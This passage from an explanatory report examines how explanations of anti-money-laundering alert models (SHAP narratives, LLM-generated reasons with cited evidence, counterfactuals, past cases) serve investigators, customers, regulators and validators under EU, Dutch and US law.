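Some evidence suggests that narratives help people understand a model. In a 2025 study by David Martens and colleagues, people generally understood a model's reasoning much better from SHAP-based narratives than from the SHAP output itself, but the narratives didn't change how often they agreed with the model.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 online participants to judge whether people earned more than a certain income or whether students would pass a course. All the participants saw predictions from GPT-4o, which were right about 70% of the time. Some also saw the model's explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive wording.

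None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy, but participants followed the prediction more often with the neutral explanation than with no explanation (p = 0.03). This increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, so neutral wording does not necessarily prevent over-reliance. In this experiment, the extremely persuasive text had less effect than the neutral text on how often people followed the prediction.

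The extremely persuasive text also made people slower to decide. Timing began only after the explanation had finished appearing word by word, so the measured times left out most of the reading. A bank that wanted to know whether narratives save time would have to count both reading time and decision time.

Marusich and colleagues used explanations that GPT-4o wrote for its own predictions, so their results may not hold for narratives based on SHAP. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested SHAP narratives, but with language models instead of human readers. The narratives explained forecasts of a household's energy use, and they didn't improve the language models' accuracy on any of five tasks. In the first task, the language models estimated how far off a forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and performance statistics,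 and 39.2% of the time when they also had the narrative.

In another task, the narratives seemed to make the language models that read them worse at detecting when a forecast was unreliable because its inputs were unlike the training data. If people were affected the same way, this would matter for reviewing money-laundering alerts, because monitoring systems look for unusual customers. But language models are poor substitutes for investigators, who can have their own reasons to be sceptical and can open the account history.

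### Citing evidence for and against

A narrative written from SHAP values can't include facts that aren't in the features. Some newer systems therefore give the language model the transactions themselves. *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection* (Pirmorad, 2025) describes an exploratory test on synthetic cases. Pirmorad turned the network of payments around an account into text and asked a language model to judge how suspicious it was and explain why.

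*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* describes a system with stricter controls. It first collects a small set of evidence, including the transactions, the customer's file, the bank's policies and similar past cases, and gives each item an identifier. A language model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. The model must cite at least one item in every paragraph and list contradicting and missing evidence separately from supporting evidence. If it cites an item that doesn't exist, or gives an amount or date that doesn't match the records, a checking program sends the text back for correction.

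A citation can pass these checks even if the language model would have reached the same conclusion without it. To test for this, the system removes an important item and runs the model again. If it removes the €35,000 transfer from the invented alert, the new reasons should no longer mention money going abroad, and the case for escalating should be weaker.

| Measure | Language model alone | With evidence retrieval | With retrieval and checks on changed facts |
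|---|---|---|---|
| Cited items that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that the cited item supports | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Reasons adjust when key evidence is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Wrong amounts, thresholds or dates | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Invented policy | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts that were escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |

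Retrieval brought most of the improvement in the citations, and the checks on changed facts mainly helped the reasons adjust to those changes. Even in the full system, about one sentence in eight was not supported by the item it cited, and the reasons failed to adjust about a quarter of the time, so an investigator would still need to open the cited records.

All of these results come from synthetic data. The main dataset contains 20,000 alerts generated from a statistical model of a real bank's records. The researchers wrote the policy documents themselves, and no investigators took part. The tests therefore show that retrieval makes a language model's reasons easier to trace, but not whether those reasons help investigators decide better or faster.

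The reasons also explain the language model's own recommendation rather than the score that raised the alert. This may help the investigator, whose main task is to find out whether the customer's activity has a reasonable explanation. The "missing evidence" heading suits that task particularly well. In the invented alert, the investigator would learn from it to ask for an invoice, which they could not learn from a SHAP chart.

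*FAA Framework* (2025) describes a language model that investigates card-fraud alerts in about seven steps. Between 72% and 83% of the steps supported its final decision. That may reflect efficient work, but it could also mean that the model mostly takes steps that confirm its first impression, whereas a good investigation includes steps that might disprove it. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system that drafts SARs. A separate program checks each draft before an investigator reviews it.

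### Counterfactuals and past cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different outcome. In the invented alert, the score would fall to 0.35 without the transfers abroad and to 0.20 without the cash, both below the alert threshold of 0.50. With an older account, it would still be 0.75. The investigator can see that the alert needed both the cash and the transfers, which the SHAP chart does not show. A model that only added up separate effects could produce the same SHAP chart, but it would still raise an alert without the transfers.

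This helps the investigator decide what to verify. If the transfers were a data error, the reason for the alert would disappear, while an error in the account's opening date would not change the outcome. But a score below the threshold doesn't mean the customer is innocent, and the investigator still has to assess the cash.

Finding a useful counterfactual is harder with real features. The system in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* found a valid one for only 58% of alerts. It also judged validity with a separate set of rules or scoring model, so a change it counted as valid might not affect the score from the model a bank uses. Some changes are numerically small but unrealistic for a customer, such as removing the cash that funded transfers abroad while keeping the transfers. Launderers could also use counterfactuals to learn how to avoid an alert, so the paper recommends restricting access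 to them and logging their use.

Investigators can use similar past cases to see how a colleague resolved the same question, and fraud analysts in the 2024 experiment asked for links to past decisions. In the invented alert, the closed case is probably the more useful of the two, because the investigator can learn from it that supplier invoices settled the question last time.

The choice of cases can also mislead. If the software matches customers on their cash totals, it might return restaurants that never sent money abroad. Five reported cases in a row would make the customer look guilty, so a bank might do better to show the most similar reported case next to the most similar closed one. The decision to close a case may also have been a mistake, which the next investigator would then repeat.

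*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* included past cases in its evidence but didn't test what they contributed. Its case notes were summaries generated from the data, covering details such as the main counterparties and unusual timing. They left out why a colleague had closed the case, which is what an investigator would most want from an old file.

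## What the case file and the law require of an explanation

From 10 July 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation requires a bank that assesses a possible suspicion to keep the information it considered and the result of its assessment, whether or not it files a SAR (EUR-Lex). A SHAP or LIME list can go into that record, but it doesn't give a reason for filing or not filing.

### Two notes on the same alert

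Under Article 69 of the Regulation, a bank must file a report if it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that money comes from crime. The suspicion has to rest on facts about the customer and the activity, which the article lists: the people involved, the size and pattern of the transactions, the links between them, where the money came from and where it went, and whether all this fits what the bank knows about the customer.

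Suppose an investigator decides to report the invented restaurant owner, whose alert scored 0.90. The file note could read:

> Model score 0.90, above the alert threshold of 0.50. Cash deposits +0.450, transfers abroad +0.325, new account +0.075. Activity suspicious. File a SAR.

Or it could read:

> The customer opened a restaurant account on 2 March and expected to deposit about €10,000 in cash a month. Between 6 and 17 April the customer made ten cash deposits totalling €40,000. On 19 April €35,000 went to a foreign company the customer had never paid before. The customer said the transfer was for kitchen equipment but has not supplied an invoice, and the company's website offers only car parts. We recommend filing a SAR because we cannot explain the amount of cash or the purpose of the transfer.

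The first note describes how the model reached a number. The financial intelligence unit can't check the three shares because it has neither the model nor the baseline. The note also doesn't identify any transactions. With the second note, an analyst could look up the foreign company immediately.

The model calculated the score from facts that the bank could report instead, although a bank might argue that the score counts as a reason too, because Article 69 also allows "any other circumstance" known to the bank. If the bank trained the model on past escalations, "+0.450" also partly reflects how often colleagues escalated customers with a lot of cash.

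Suppose the customer produces a genuine invoice for the equipment, and the restaurant's till records account for the cash. The investigator would close the alert and rewrite the end of the second note to explain why. The SHAP values would stay the same, because the model doesn't use the invoice or the till records as features. SHAP values that fit both decisions equally well can't be the reason for either.

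A closing note therefore needs as much substance as a SAR, although it can be shorter. It should state what looked unusual, which innocent explanation the investigator accepted and what evidence supported it. One of Oztas's interviewees described a drop-down list of five reasons, which would leave most of this out. In the United States, FinCEN has long asked for SAR narratives that cover who, what, when, where, why and how, and a closing note can answer the same questions.

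The investigator also has to find all the transactions that belong in the report. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) announced that the Dutch central bank had fined the online bank bunq €2.6 million for weaknesses in its controls in 2021 and 2022. According to Techzine's *Bunq bank hit with €2.6M fine for insufficient money laundering monitoring*, the case centred on four customers whom bunq had reported without including all of their linked suspicious transactions. A SHAP explanation that cited a feature such as "total cash over three months" wouldn't have identified the missing transactions, though the fine itself didn't involve SHAP.

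Banks must keep these records for five years after the customer leaves. If the restaurant owner stays until 2037, someone could still need to understand a 2027 note in 2042. By then the bank will probably have retrained the model many times, and a new SHAP calculation could rank the features differently. An investigator who relied on the list should save it as it appeared on the screen, with the model version and the baseline.

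### Automated decisions and human review

Article 76 of the Regulation allows banks to make decisions with automated systems, including AI, under three conditions. The system may use only data from the bank's customer due diligence. A person must intervene meaningfully in any decision to start, refuse or continue a customer relationship, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. The customer must be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a SAR.

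Closing an alert and filing a SAR are not among the decisions that need human intervention. A bank might therefore argue that software may close alerts by itself, provided this doesn't reduce the checks on the customer. SARs have to go through the bank's compliance officer, so a person is at least formally involved. Banks that exchange information about risky customers may share AI-generated information only if people adequately oversaw the process that produced it.

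The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, also gives people a more general right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way (Article 22, as paraphrased in Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026). Exceptions come with safeguards. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for automatically suspending drivers who had low ratings or whom its system flagged for suspected fraud. Uber has appealed.

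National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* considers a nominal review or routine approval by an employee unlikely to satisfy the GDPR, and advises companies to check that the reviewer has the information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation. An attribution might supply some of the information, but not the authority or the time to use it. In several of the experiments on over-reliance, people accepted most of the wrong advice they received, with or without explanations. To show that its reviews are meaningful, a bank would do better to record how often investigators override the model and how often those overrides are correct.

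The EU Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about a German credit-scoring agency that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. Courts might treat a score differently if a bank produces it for its own investigators, but the ruling gives banks another reason to make sure that investigators don't simply follow the score.

The EU's AI Act adds little to these requirements. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the Dutch Banking Association notes that anti-money-laundering systems are not currently in that category. The Act's right to an explanation, which Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) describes, covers decisions made with high-risk systems, so it doesn't normally extend to laundering alerts. The association argues that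 customers lose no protection as a result, because the GDPR and the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation already cover them. Banks have an interest in that view, but Article 76 of that regulation partly supports it by giving customers a right to an explanation of some of the same decisions.

### What the customer may learn

Customers can receive much less information than investigators do. A&O Shearman's *The Dutch Hague Court upholds Bunq's decision in GDPR data access case* describes how a Dutch court weighed a customer's interests against the bank's. Bunq asked the customer to document the source of his income, then blocked his account before the deadline for replying. He sent the documents, and bunq unblocked the account the same day. He then asked for the personal data behind the decision, the reasons for the investigation and the logic of the system.

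Bunq gave him a good deal of data, including his risk score, the number of his payments and the public websites its staff had consulted. It also told him its monitoring system had flagged a payment. But it refused to explain the system's logic or give more detail about the investigation, arguing that criminals could use the information to avoid detection.

The Hague District Court sided with bunq on 9 September 2024. An algorithm had flagged the payment without human involvement, but employees had decided to investigate, block the account and unblock it. The court therefore found no automated decision, and bunq didn't have to disclose the algorithm's logic. The court also rejected the customer's request for more detail about the investigation, giving more weight to preventing crime than to his interest in knowing why bunq had investigated him. It added that he already had some explanation,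 because he knew a payment was the cause and could see all his payments.

That explanation was too thin for someone with hundreds of payments to tell easily which one looked suspicious. An innocent customer who doesn't know the reason also can't correct a mistake in the data. This matters because data errors are among the mistakes that attributions expose best. But a fuller explanation could also help launderers evade detection. A launderer who learned that cash followed by a transfer within two days had raised the alert could wait longer next time.

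The customer was Brenno de Winter, a cybersecurity expert and privacy activist. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reported that he would appeal. He believes bunq uses algorithms to classify customers' risk as well as to check individual payments.

The new Regulation will keep much of this secrecy. Article 73 prohibits a bank from telling customers that it is assessing, or has assessed, their transactions for a possible report. If the bank closes the restaurant owner's account, the owner can ask why, but the bank can't reveal a SAR. It is unclear how much a bank can explain when the same facts led to both the suspicion and the closure. The bank can still ask ordinary questions about the business, such as what a payment was for, without revealing how the model weighs its features.

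A court can sometimes see material that the customer can't. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on an automated credit assessment in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts From Luxembourg* (2026), the company must explain, in terms the person can understand, which personal data it used and how. If the company believes that this would expose trade secrets, it must give the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it wouldn't have helped de Winter unless the Dutch court had found one. But customers have a similar indirect route under the Regulation's introductory text, which the Dutch Banking Association quotes. They can ask the data protection authority to check whether a bank handled their data lawfully.

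Some critics think such checks don't go far enough. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation, objects that the EU's draft guidelines on monitoring ignore customers' position, and says customers should be able to judge whether a bank collects more data than it needs. Giving investigators better explanations would not answer this objection, because customers would still not see them. The foundation also wants a complete ban on automated risk profiling in crime-fighting, and cites discrimination by Dutch banks.

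### No required method

The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, the GDPR and the AI Act don't require SHAP, LIME or any other named method. According to Holland FinTech, an appeal court in a case between bunq and the Dutch central bank found that Dutch law also doesn't prescribe how a bank must carry out its customer due diligence.

The EU is preparing more detailed guidance. Its new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, published draft guidelines in June 2026. The *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026) lists a framework for monitoring transactions as one of the guidelines' three parts. AMLA also has until July 2027 to issue guidelines on signs of suspicious activity. Those guidelines could give banks a common vocabulary for translating features into typologies.

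In the United States, banks have long worked from model-risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the OCC, issued in 2011. Under this guidance, banks should check whether a model's design is sound, monitor the model in use, and compare its results with actual outcomes. In 2021, federal agencies clarified that the guidance doesn't have the force of law and that banks can apply it flexibly to anti-money-laundering systems. Neither document names SHAP or LIME. Regulators can replace guidance more easily than legislators can change a law, so banks need to check which version is in force.

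In Hong Kong, the HKMA took a similar approach in its 2019 principles on AI. It told banks to make each system as explainable as its importance requires, and rejected the excuse that a model is a "black box". It let banks choose the method.

A bank is also free to choose a simpler system. Turksen, Benson and Adamyk (2024), in *Legal implications of automated suspicious transaction monitoring*, interviewed bank managers and software developers in Ukraine, Estonia and Poland. They suggest that banks without the staff to run complex models may be better off with rules, which are easier to control and explain. So a vendor can reasonably claim that SHAP helps a bank document its model, but not that the law requires SHAP.

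### Attributions in validation and audit

Even if attributions don't improve a single decision, they can show a validator what the model responds to across thousands of customers.

The Dutch Banking Association's method estimates how many alerts each laundering risk accounts for by dividing summed SHAP values by the alert threshold. This counts a high-scoring alert as more than one. The shares in the invented alert add up to 0.85, so with a threshold of 0.50 it counts as 1.7 alerts. A bank could instead divide each of an alert's positive shares by their total. The invented alert would then count as one, with 0.53 for cash, 0.38 for transfers abroad and 0.09 for the new account.

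The bank can repeat the calculation for only those alerts that led to SARs. An invented month might look like this:

| Risk linked to the features | Alerts | SARs | SARs per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring | 60 | 3 | 5 |
| Cash moved abroad | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| No known risk (branch, account age) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A validator would want to know why structuring takes up so much of investigators' time but leads to so few reports. The last row might show that the model had learned the habits of investigators who escalated everything from one branch.

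Low numbers are harder to interpret. The association points out that a risk with few alerts may simply be rare, so it recommends also checking whether the model has enough relevant features to detect it. If investigators record the risk behind each SAR, the bank can count SARs by recorded risk and compare those counts with the ones from the attributions. If the attributions put most SARs under structuring while investigators wrote mainly about transfers abroad, either the bank has linked its features to the wrong risks or the model is finding the right customers for different reasons.

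Grouping features by risk also reduces the instability of SHAP rankings. If retraining moves credit from "cash in the last month" to "cash in the last three months", the total for structuring may hardly change. But changing the baseline, for example to compare restaurants with other restaurants, could lower the structuring count even if the model stays the same. Auditors who compare one year with the next therefore need to check that the bank used the same baseline in both.

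### Suspicious customers who never raise an alert

Adding up attributions across alerts can't show what the model missed, because customers without an alert are not in the total. Calculating SHAP values for those customers wouldn't solve the problem either. If a launderer scores 0.06 and the baseline is 0.05, that customer's SHAP values add up to only 0.01.

Sometimes the individual values would still be informative. For example, cash might add 0.30 to the score while years of steady account history subtract 0.29, and a validator could then ask whether the model gives account history too much weight. But this works only after someone has identified the customer as suspicious. If the customer launders money through false invoices that no feature captures, the values can't reveal the invoices. In missed cases the model's score is too low to reflect the behaviour, so the Dutch Banking Association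 advises banks to have people decide which risk each case belongs to.

The association recommends looking for such customers through below-the-line sampling, in which investigators review some customers whose scores were too low to raise an alert. At 20 minutes each, 500 reviews would take about 170 hours. If investigators found nothing suspicious in a random sample of that size, the true rate of suspicious customers could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 in every million. The association adds that these reviews are often quicker than normal ones and may not involve contacting the customer, so investigators could overlook launderers even in the sample.

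Banks can improve their chances by deliberately choosing part of the sample, for example from customers with large transaction volumes. They can also check whether the model would have caught the customers they reported under the old rules. This check covers only cases the bank already knew about, so it can't replace the random sample.
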